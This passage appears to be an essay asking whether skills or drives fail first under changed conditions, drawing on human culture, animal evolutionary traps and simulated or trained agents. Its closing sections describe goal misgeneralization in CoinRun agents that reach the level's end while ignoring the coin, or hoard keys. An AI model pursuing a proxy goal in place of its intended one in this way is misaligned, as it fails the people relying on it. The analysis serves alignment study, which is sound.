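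Copying doesn't improve anything by itself, however. Henrich and McElreath explain a model by Alan Rogers in which some individuals test the environment for themselves, at some loss of fitness, and others copy. Copiers do very well while they are rare. As they become common, more of them copy from other copiers, and their information goes out of date when conditions change. Copying spreads until copiers do no better than testers, and the population ends up no better adapted than one without copiers. Culture repairs skills only if it also reduces the fitness lost by testing or lets small improvements build up.

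Culture can sometimes also adjust drives. Infants and other primates dislike chili peppers because the active chemical triggers pain receptors in the mouth. Researchers tried to train rats to like chili and failed. Yet people who see others enjoying it learn to enjoy it too. According to Boyd and colleagues, they still feel the burning but come to experience it as pleasure. The traditional use of chili in meat dishes probably protected people from infection, though they didn't know that. In Fiji, taboos stop pregnant women from eating fish that may be toxic, and women who keep the same taboos give quite different reasons for them.

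These examples count against the idea that learning corrects skills but not drives. People learned to like something they had an inherited dislike of, and this probably helped them. But Boyd and colleagues also say that people copy successful and prestigious individuals in harmful things, such as climbing dangerous peaks and religious celibacy. Culture can therefore bring a drive closer to fitness or take it further away, whereas hunters correct a kayak that won't steer because they want to shoot straight.

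### Who reached the Moon

In June 1965 James McDivitt, an experienced test pilot, tried to reach the spent upper stage of his Gemini 4 capsule's rocket by pointing the capsule at it and firing his thrusters, but the stage drew away. He gave up after using a large part of his fuel. This wasn't a clean test of intuition, because he had no radar and the stage was hard to see in the dark. Six months later, with radar, a computer and a planned series of maneuvers, Gemini 6 came within about a foot of Gemini 7.

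A capable individual thus failed when first facing unfamiliar conditions, and an organization fixed the problem within months. The rest of the program followed a similar pattern. NASA's Ranger probes were meant to photograph the Moon from close up. The first six failed, and the seventh succeeded in 1964. About 400,000 people eventually worked on the Apollo program.

The theory of orbits did much better than the machines. Engineers correctly calculated a path to the Moon before anything had flown there, which is the best evidence here that reasoning can reach beyond experience. But astronomers already had centuries of observations of the Moon and planets when Newton explained their motion. Spacecraft obey the same laws, so spaceflight was a less unfamiliar test of the theory than of the pilot's skills.

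If the ability to repair counts as a capability, the Moon landing shows that human groups have it even in conditions far from any their ancestors knew. But the landing is also evidence that individual skills tend to work poorly when people first use them in such conditions.

### Counting only the successes

Lists of human achievements select for successes such as vaccines and Moon rockets, and leave out the centuries in which physicians bled their patients and alchemists tried to make gold. Discussions of misfiring drives have the opposite bias, because writers choose examples where something went wrong, such as ice cream and contraception, and rarely mention drives that still work, such as thirst.

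An invented example shows how much this can distort the comparison. Suppose people attempt 1,000 new tasks and succeed at 50 at first and 200 after years of work. Suppose also that 80 of 100 evolved drives still lead people to things that help them survive and reproduce. If a history of achievement describes the 200 successes and an article on evolutionary mismatch describes the 20 drives that no longer help, a reader of both would conclude that skills always carry over and drives never do. Yet 80 percent of the drives still do so, while people succeed at 5 percent of the tasks at first and 20 percent after years of work.

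The evidence that human skills fail in unfamiliar conditions is also biased, toward failures. Psychologists kept using Wason's card puzzle for 50 years because people get it wrong. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage similarly complain that anyone in their field can design problems that produce good or bad reasoning. A fairer test would decide which situations to include before scoring any of them. For example, researchers could record everything new that a group of migrants met in their first year in another country, then score whether the migrants' judgment got them what they wanted in each case and whether getting it was good for them.

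## Other animals in altered environments

A migrant to a new country can learn from the people who live there. Most animals have no such store of accumulated knowledge, so their behavior in a changed environment depends more directly on their evolved traits and what they have learned in their own lifetimes. If their drives also stop promoting fitness there, a large increase in capability isn't necessary for this to happen.

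### How an evolutionary trap forms

In an evolutionary trap, a once reliable cue leads an animal to a harmful choice. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, call it an ecological trap if the animal is choosing a habitat. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) cite this work and *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps* (Robertson, Rehage and Sih, 2013), and use "evolutionary trap" for the most severe cases, in which animals can prefer the option that is worst for their fitness.

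In a hypothetical example, a female insect finds water by the light it reflects and flies toward the strongest signal. Where there are only ponds and dry ground, this rule leads her to a pond, where 40 of her eggs hatch. Then someone lays out a black plastic sheet that gives a stronger signal than any pond. Her eyes and her preference work as before, but she now lays her eggs on the sheet, and none hatch.

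Poisoning the pond would also create a trap, without adding any new object. *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (2012) uses a model to suggest that damaging existing habitat is more likely to cause extinction than adding a new trap. A plausible reason is that a plastic sheet leaves the pond intact for any insect that still chooses it.

### Beetles on beer bottles

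In *Beetles on the Bottle*, Gwynne and Rentz (1983) describe male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with short brown beer bottles called "stubbies". They put four bottles on open ground, and within half an hour two had attracted beetles. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and none left until the researchers removed them, according to WGBH's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013). One male stayed on while ants bit his genitals. The bottles had long been dry, so the beetles weren't attracted by beer.

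Gwynne and Rentz suggest that the males responded to the color of the glass and to small bumps on it, which reflect light much like a female's dimpled wing cases. Females are also larger than males, so a bottle may look like an exceptionally large female. This explanation is tentative because they observed six beetles and one kind of bottle.

The males could still fly to a target and mount it, so their motor skills worked. What went wrong depends on what they were pursuing. If a male wants a female, he mistook the bottle for one. If he wants something large, brown and dimpled, he found it, but pursuing it no longer improves his fitness. His refusal to leave slightly favors the second explanation, since an animal trying to fertilize eggs might notice that nothing was happening, although he may have no way to notice.

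As in the constructed model, poor skill and weak coupling can lower fitness equally, so an observer who doesn't know the beetle's goal can't tell how much of the loss each caused.

The beetles' poor discrimination may even have been good design. In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, an interview with both researchers, Gwynne says that males of various animals make mating errors but that he has never heard of a female doing so. He explains that sperm is cheap. If a real mating gains a male *G* offspring and a wasted attempt costs him *L*, he should try whenever the probability *p* that the object is a female satisfies:

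*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If a male beetle gains 50 times as many offspring from a mating as he loses from a wasted attempt, he should try to mate with anything that has more than about a 2 percent chance of being a female. A fussier male would have left fewer offspring in ancestral conditions. Bottles made mistakes more harmful because males stayed on them and, as Rentz recalls, ants dragged the beetles off. He saw pieces of many beetles on the ground around the more attractive bottles.

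### Insects that mistake roads for water

Light reflected from water is polarized, meaning that its waves vibrate mostly in one plane. More than 300 species of aquatic insect fly toward such light to find water, according to *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies* (Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026). Natural water polarizes 30 to 70 percent of the light it reflects, while asphalt, glass and dark car paint commonly polarize 80 to 99 percent, so a parked car can give a stronger signal than a pond. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* reports that this mistake generally causes complete reproductive failure, because eggs laid on such surfaces don't hatch.

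Researchers have isolated this cue better than Gwynne and Rentz could isolate the features of a bottle. *Horsefly reactions to black surfaces* (2020) reports that a glass-covered test surface attracted horseflies but a matte one did not. It also proposes a matte layer for solar panels, which would protect water-seeking insects without changing the insects themselves.

An insect would behave this way whether it wanted water and mistook something else for it, or wanted strongly polarized light. Most people would assume the first, since it seems natural that an insect about to lay eggs wants water. Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues separated the two possibilities with four trays, which they placed beside real water at 20 sites in western Mexico.

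| Tray | Contains water | Highest polarization of visible light |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No | 80% |
| Green | Yes | 79% |
| Lined with steel | Yes | 21% |
| Lined with steel | No | 19% |

An insect that follows polarization should prefer the green trays, wet or dry, while one that relies on other signs of water should prefer the two filled trays. Some species did prefer the strongly polarizing surfaces, but others favored water or color, and most of the species at each locality weren't attracted to the traps at all. So a changed cue doesn't mislead every species, perhaps because some check several cues at once.

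The experiment provides less evidence about egg-laying, because the researchers saw 130 males and only 6 females, and they analyzed the males' perching, patrolling and fighting. A male on a dry tray may be waiting for females or may just want a good lookout.

### Where researchers can tell what failed

The failure is easier to identify when an animal decides in several steps. *Can Fish Escape the Evolutionary Trap Induced by Microplastics?*, a 2025 study, follows fish from seeing and smelling plastic particles to swallowing them, and treats each step as a chance to make or correct a mistake. A fish that takes in a particle and spits it out after feeling it was presumably seeking food and misjudged the particle by sight. When a fish swallows the plastic, it remains unclear whether its goal or its judgment failed.

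Another 2025 study, *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss*, found that young reef fish settled on dead coral when adults of their species were there. They would rarely choose dead coral otherwise, so they can evidently tell it from living coral, but they give the company of adults more weight. That may have made sense when adults lived mainly on healthy reefs. Learning from others saved Amundsen, but it can also lead an animal to settle in poor habitat.

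Lake sturgeon begin spawning in response to water temperature and the phase of the moon. *Mismatch in Chronology of Environmental Cues That Initiate Spawning Increases Predation Risk* (2026) reports that climate change has shifted their spawning and that the altered conditions lowered larval survival in experiments with predators. The fish sense the temperature accurately, but it no longer predicts good conditions for their young, so they can spawn at the wrong time. One could call this an outdated belief about the river or an outdated urge to spawn, and the fish's behavior gives no reason to prefer either description.

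The evidence needed to decide is missing in most cases. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection*, a 2019 study of midges, reports that researchers have put more effort into documenting ecological traps than into understanding the sensory or cognitive mechanisms behind them.

Counting traps would also be an unfair way to compare skills with drives. A case counts as a trap only if the animal reaches the harmful option, so its movement skills must have worked. A bird that flies into a window while trying to reach the trees behind it has misjudged its path. It may die, just as a beetle attracted to a bottle may, but its death isn't counted as a trap because it had no preference for glass. A list of evolutionary traps will therefore make skills look more reliable than they are, as a list of inventions does for humans. The traps show that drives can misfire in animals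 with no general intelligence, which supports half of the shared-failure reading, but they are much weaker evidence about how often skills fail.

### Escape by learning or selection

*Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) describes how animals usually respond to something new in ways that worked before. They attack what smells like food and flee from what looks like danger. This first response is immediate transfer, and some animals can later correct it. *Introduced species as evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Sherman and colleagues, 2005) discusses both learning and evolution as ways for native species to adjust to introduced ones.

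Some traps allow an animal only one response in its life, according to *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* (2021). An insect that lays all its eggs on asphalt and dies soon afterwards gets no information about its mistake and no second chance to respond. Its failure to correct itself therefore doesn't show that drives are harder to correct than skills.

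Selection can work quickly in a severe trap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insect population of 10,000 breeds once a year, and that each insect leaves 1.5 descendants on average if it lays its eggs in water. Half of the insects lay on asphalt and leave none, so the average falls to 0.75. If nothing else changes, the population shrinks to about 100 in 16 years. Now suppose that 1 percent of the original insects carry an inherited trait that makes them ignore asphalt, so they leave twice as many descendants as the others. The population falls to about 2,900 in six years and then recovers, and carriers are the majority from the seventh year.

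Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman warn that a population may fall below a critical size before it can adapt. In the example, a population that started without the trait would probably die out. Recovery also requires asphalt to remain the main danger for long enough.

Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues looked for signs of such selection by comparing insects from localities with 0, 10, 137 and 257 cars visible in satellite images. They expected insects near more cars to be less attracted to polarizing surfaces, but found few significant differences. Selection may be weak there, or the insects may already have had other ways to avoid the traps. The study had only one locality for each number of cars, so local differences in species or water could also have hidden an effect.

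### Brain size, innovation and survival in birds

If greater capability tends to detach behavior from fitness, more capable species should do worse when their surroundings change. In 2005, Daniel Sol and colleagues tested nearly the opposite prediction, that large brains help animals cope with novelty. They used records of 645 introductions of birds to new regions, covering 195 species. The records included failed introductions, so they weren't limited to memorable cases, as the stories of stranded explorers are. Species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves, even after the researchers allowed for the effort put into each introduction.

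Sol and colleagues later found the same pattern in more than 400 introductions of mammals. A 2011 study of reptiles and amphibians, *Smart Moves*, found it in six of seven regions, but in Australasia smaller-brained species did better. Large brains need a lot of energy, which may make them a burden where food is scarce.

Brain size is only an indirect measure of capability. Ducatez, Sol and others (2020) instead used more than 3,800 published reports of wild birds eating new foods or feeding in new ways. In one report, cormorants in New Zealand timed their fishing to ferry arrivals and caught fish confused by the propellers. Among 8,641 species, those with at least one such innovation reported had a lower risk of extinction and were more likely to have stable or growing populations. The result held when the researchers adjusted for how much scientists had studied each species, which matters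 because people notice more innovations in birds they watch more.

Innovation reduced the extinction risk from habitat destruction, but not from invasive species or overexploitation, such as hunting. Many parrots, primates and whales are flexible in their behavior but still endangered. Sol explains in McGill University's *Innovative birds are less vulnerable to extinction* that the most innovative species have longer generations, which makes them more vulnerable to hunting. Their populations are slow to replace adults that hunters kill, even if the birds are good at finding new ways to feed.

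The evidence is also mixed on whether brain size matters because it makes birds inventive. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* (2021) found almost no correlation between brain size and innovation rate in 144 introduced species (*r* = −0.046). But in *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* (2024), an experiment with 203 birds of 15 species, the species that were better at reaching hidden food had larger brains and had invented more feeding techniques in the wild.

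The same experiment tested reversal learning, in which a bird has to abandon a cue that used to lead to food and follow another. Performance was unrelated to problem-solving, innovation or brain size. Escaping an evolutionary trap requires a very similar ability. Innovative birds may therefore survive because they find new ways to get food, without being any better at abandoning a cue that has become misleading.

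### What the birds say about capability and fitness

In the bird studies, more capable species on average maintained their populations better in altered environments, and the pattern appears in several groups of animals. These results count against a simple rule that more capability makes behavior serve fitness less well.

But these studies measure survival, and birds, like humans, can survive even when coupling is weak. Suppose two species have the same number of options, but one has a skill of 0.5 and the other 0.8. If coupling is 0.9 in the less skilled species, the more skilled one will have higher fitness as long as its coupling is above 0.56. The evidence is therefore compatible with some loss of coupling as capability grows, provided the loss is too small to cancel the benefit. To rule out such a loss, researchers would have to test whether innovative species fall into traps less often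 than others, and count the offspring of those that do.

Yudkowsky can accept all of this, since he restricts his claim to minds whose capabilities have already become general. Even the most inventive bird may be below that threshold. But he then has to identify something that changes when capabilities become general, because his argument can't rest on capability as such.

One candidate is the ability to create new conditions. These animals lacked it, since people made the bottles, the asphalt and most of the other changes. The cormorants exploit ferries skillfully, but they get real fish, not a more tempting substitute that they made themselves.

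Understanding may be another difference between humans and other animals. Soares observes that people can learn what selection favored and still not want it. A beetle can't learn this, so its attachment to a bottle isn't evidence of what it would want if it could. Other animals can show that a drive may misfire without a leap in capability, but not whether understanding the mistake would change the drive.

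## Simulated evolution and trained agents

A simulated creature's goals are numbers that researchers can usually inspect. Researchers can also measure its skills separately from its goals, and change one feature of its environment while keeping the rest the same. Neither human history nor field studies of insects allow this.

### The best reward for a limited learner

Many of these simulations use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a numerical reward. A programmer usually decides what earns reward. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues asked which reward natural selection would favor.

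Their optimal reward problem has two levels. During its life, an agent learns to get as much reward as it can. An outer search tries out different rewards and keeps the one whose learners end up with the highest fitness:

best reward = arg max over *R* of E[*F*(*h*)]

Here *R* is a possible internal reward, *h* is everything that happens in the life of an agent that learns from *R*, and *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that life. E is the average over a range of environments and over chance events in each life, and "arg max" means the *R* that makes this average largest. Fitness itself is one of the candidate rewards, so the best reward leads to at least as much average fitness as using fitness as the reward, and it can lead to much more.

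In one of their experiments, a simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps on a grid of nine squares that form three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can't see it from any other square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. Fitness is the number of worms eaten. The bird learns what its actions lead to and plans accordingly, but its plans take no account of where it has just looked. The researchers searched over rewards that combined eating with novelty, meaning doing something the bird hadn't recently done in the same situation.

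| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the bird acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness alone | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating ate about one worm in its life, because it kept expecting food where it had found some before and got stuck. Even random wandering worked better. The best reward compensated for a flaw in the bird's planning by making it search the corridors systematically.

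An agent's limited understanding of the world can explain why the best reward differs from fitness. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a full understanding of the world would do best by wanting descendants. Without that understanding, it does better if it also values intermediate steps such as eating and having sex. So even a creature that could represent fitness, which early humans could not, might leave more descendants if it had proxy drives.

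### When the environment changes

The best reward is best only for the environments and the learner used in the search. Singh and colleagues didn't move their birds to a new environment, but their reward formula indicates what would happen. The novelty part of the reward is 0.989 × (1 − 1/*k*), where *k* is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that situation. Suppose a new worm always appeared where the bird was standing. If the bird stayed and ate at every step, *k* would remain 1, so it would get nothing for novelty and only 0.147 for eating. An action it had last taken there 20 steps earlier would give it about 0.94. A bird rewarded for fitness alone would stay and eat, but this one should keep leaving the food to wander through empty corridors, even though it knows the grid as well as ever.

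Swapping the effects of the actions for moving left and right halfway through the bird's life would instead damage its skill. The bird predicts the result of an action from how often each result has followed that action, so after 100 moves with the old result, it needs 100 more with the new one before it considers both equally likely. Until then it plans badly, though its drives suit the environment as well as before.

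Learning eventually corrects the bird's predictions, but its weights on eating and novelty stay fixed for its lifetime. The simulation fixes them by design, so this is not evidence that drives resist correction in general. The design also resembles the retraining reading, because each bird inherits a reward and a way of learning but no knowledge of the grid, so a bird born after the swap would have nothing to unlearn.

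Some drives help agents adapt to change. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, agents could open boxes, but the boxes contained no food until halfway through the agents' lives. The best reward found in the search made agents open the empty boxes, so they already knew how to reach the food when it arrived. This drive to play helped because every life in the search had included the same change.

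The learner can change too. A bird that remembered where it had looked would have less need for a reward that favors novelty so heavily over eating. This gives some support to the asymmetry reading, because a species whose reasoning improves quickly will have drives tuned to a weaker mind. But a drive that is no longer optimal may still serve fitness well, especially if better reasoning makes the creature more successful at everything it does.

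### Creatures that inherit their likings

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) simulated a population of creatures that had to survive and reproduce, with no outside score deciding which ones did. Each creature had two small neural networks. The first, which it inherited, rated how good its current situation was. The second determined its actions, starting from inherited settings that learning then adjusted. When the first network's rating rose, the creature became more likely to repeat what it had just done.

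Populations that both evolved and learned survived longest on average. Those that only learned lasted nearly as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner.

Ackley and Littman also tracked the genes involved in approaching food. In early generations, the genes that made creatures value being near food hardly varied, while the genes for their initial actions varied more. Creatures still had to learn to approach food, so they needed a reliable liking for it. In later generations, creatures approached food from birth, and the genes for initial actions had become uniform while the genes for valuing food varied more. Ackley and Littman saw this as a version of the Baldwin effect, in which behavior that animals once had to learn gradually becomes innate.

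If Ackley and Littman are right, selection maintains a drive only as long as learning depends on it. A creature that approaches food from birth could have almost no liking for food and still eat well. If food then began to look different, its inherited skill would fail, and it would have to learn again using an evaluation that no longer favored food. The drive would have failed long before the creature's behavior changed. Ackley and Littman didn't test this, but their result is a reason not to assume that inherited drives are always more stable than inherited skills.

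Their creatures also had an easy task. *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) points out that the evaluation network received direct signals of the creature's health and energy, which determined whether it died or reproduced. Batali and Grundy gave their own agents information that was harder to interpret. Each world had 16 states and four actions. In one world, an agent's fitness depended on the number of 1s in a four-digit binary number. Two 1s raised fitness, while three or four lowered it.

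In some of these worlds, agents evolved evaluations that were accurate enough to guide learning but systematically distorted. The distortions often improved behavior by exploiting regularities in the world. So a drive can serve fitness better by representing it slightly wrongly, as the curious bird's did. Presumably the same distortions would do harm if the regularities disappeared.

Learning can also interfere with selection. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) found an effect in their learning agents that counteracted evolution, and they removed it by making mating itself always rewarding. In their simulation, learning kept agents alive where evolution alone led to extinction, but it also hid how poorly adapted some of them were, which may slow selection against their flaws.

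### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known test that measures skills and goals separately uses trained agents instead of evolved ones. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, its only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then moved it to random places. The agents still competently reached the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

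An agent running to the end sometimes hits the coin by accident, so the researchers calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it. Their trained agents hit it more often than that, so the coin may still have had some influence on them.

The experiment proves that an agent can keep its skills and pursue the wrong goal. It can't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose a change that left the skills usable, moving the coin but keeping the same kinds of obstacles. The agents had also practiced coping with new obstacles, since the layout varied across training levels, but the coin was always at the end. The skill score doesn't measure transfer either, because the researchers counted agents that died or got stuck in the training levels, not in the levels with a moved coin.

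When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels, agents became much better at pursuing it in the test. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level went on to seek coins anywhere in it. This suggests that goals, like skills, generalize when training varies the relevant features. But as the Goodfire essay argued, instilling the right goal takes more careful design. In these experiments, someone had to know which feature to vary. Langosco and colleagues also think the conditions for goal misgeneralization are easy to meet, because most real tasks require varied training and offer many proxies for the intended goal.

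Another of their experiments is closer to the human taste for sugar. An agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key increased its reward. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it even tried to pick up the keys displayed in its own inventory.

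Goals can be hard to identify even in a simulation. Like Ackley and Littman's creatures, the CoinRun agents had one part that evaluated situations and another that chose actions. The evaluating part gave the highest value to being next to the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made this wall passable, the agents ran straight through it all 114 times they reached it. Someone who looked only at the evaluations would have concluded that the agents wanted to be at the wall, but they moved as if they wanted to go right.

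Langosco and colleagues also tested whether their formal definition could be used to identify a failure of skill. They used a simple grid in which one agent had memorized a route and got stuck when it started from a different square. Under the definition, the probability that this agent's behavior was goal-directed was 7 percent, compared with over 99.9 percent for an agent that reliably walked to the wrong place. Because these examples were constructed, they show that the method can distinguish the two kinds of failure, but not which is more common.

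*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, used an agent that kept learning in the changed levels without any information about reward. It describes the result as correct generalization of the goal. If so, a goal can be corrected even without a signal that it is wrong. But this doesn't help the goal transfer immediately, since the agent needed experience of the new levels.

These experiments used small agents in simple games, so they are now mainly of historical interest as demonstrations. Newer work addresses parts of the problem. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), evolution sets a network's starting state and learning refines it. The paper is more relevant to how evolution speeds up learning than to which goals result. OpenAI's more recent experiment with language models tested trained values but not skills.

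### An experiment with matched changes

None of these studies changes the conditions for skills and drives by the same amount. An experiment could do this with simulated foragers that inherit a liking for red fruit and learn to find it by scent. At first, redness would correlate at 0.9 with nourishment, and scent at 0.9 with the location of red fruit. The researchers would then lower one or both correlations to 0.3.

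In the skill and coupling model, the two changes are equally damaging at first if foragers rely on these cues alone. The table shows the model's predictions as percentages of the original level. The last column shows the predictions if learning fully restores skill but leaves the liking for red unchanged.

| Cue that becomes less reliable | Attainment at first | Fitness at first | Fitness after learning |
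|---|---|---|---|
| Scent, which guides the skill | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| Redness, which the drive responds to | 100% | 33% | 33% |
| Both | 33% | 11% | 33% |

The foragers might do better than this, for example by using shape when scent fails. The researchers would first switch off learning and measure immediate transfer. If fitness fell much less when scent became unreliable than when redness did, the asymmetry reading would be right about first contact. Similar losses would favor the shared-failure reading. The researchers would then switch learning back on and measure how far fitness recovered in each case.

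For a fair test, drives must be able to change within a lifetime, and genes must determine how easily they do so. Otherwise the researchers would have decided the last column in advance. The foragers would also need equally varied experience of both cues before the change, since this mattered a lot in CoinRun. To learn how often each failure occurs, the researchers would have to draw many changes at random from a list fixed beforehand and repeat the test in many different worlds.

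A population that doesn't learn would show how quickly selection alone repairs skills and drives. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* describes a simulation of such a population, whose agents change only through mutation.

Yudkowsky restricts his claim to general capabilities, which simple foragers would still lack. They also wouldn't create their own distribution shift. More capable agents might learn to grow fruit that was redder than any wild fruit and had no food value. The researchers couldn't keep such a change equal for skills and drives, because the agents would decide what to build. But they could put copies of the original foragers into the world the later agents had built and see how well the copies' skills and drives held up there.
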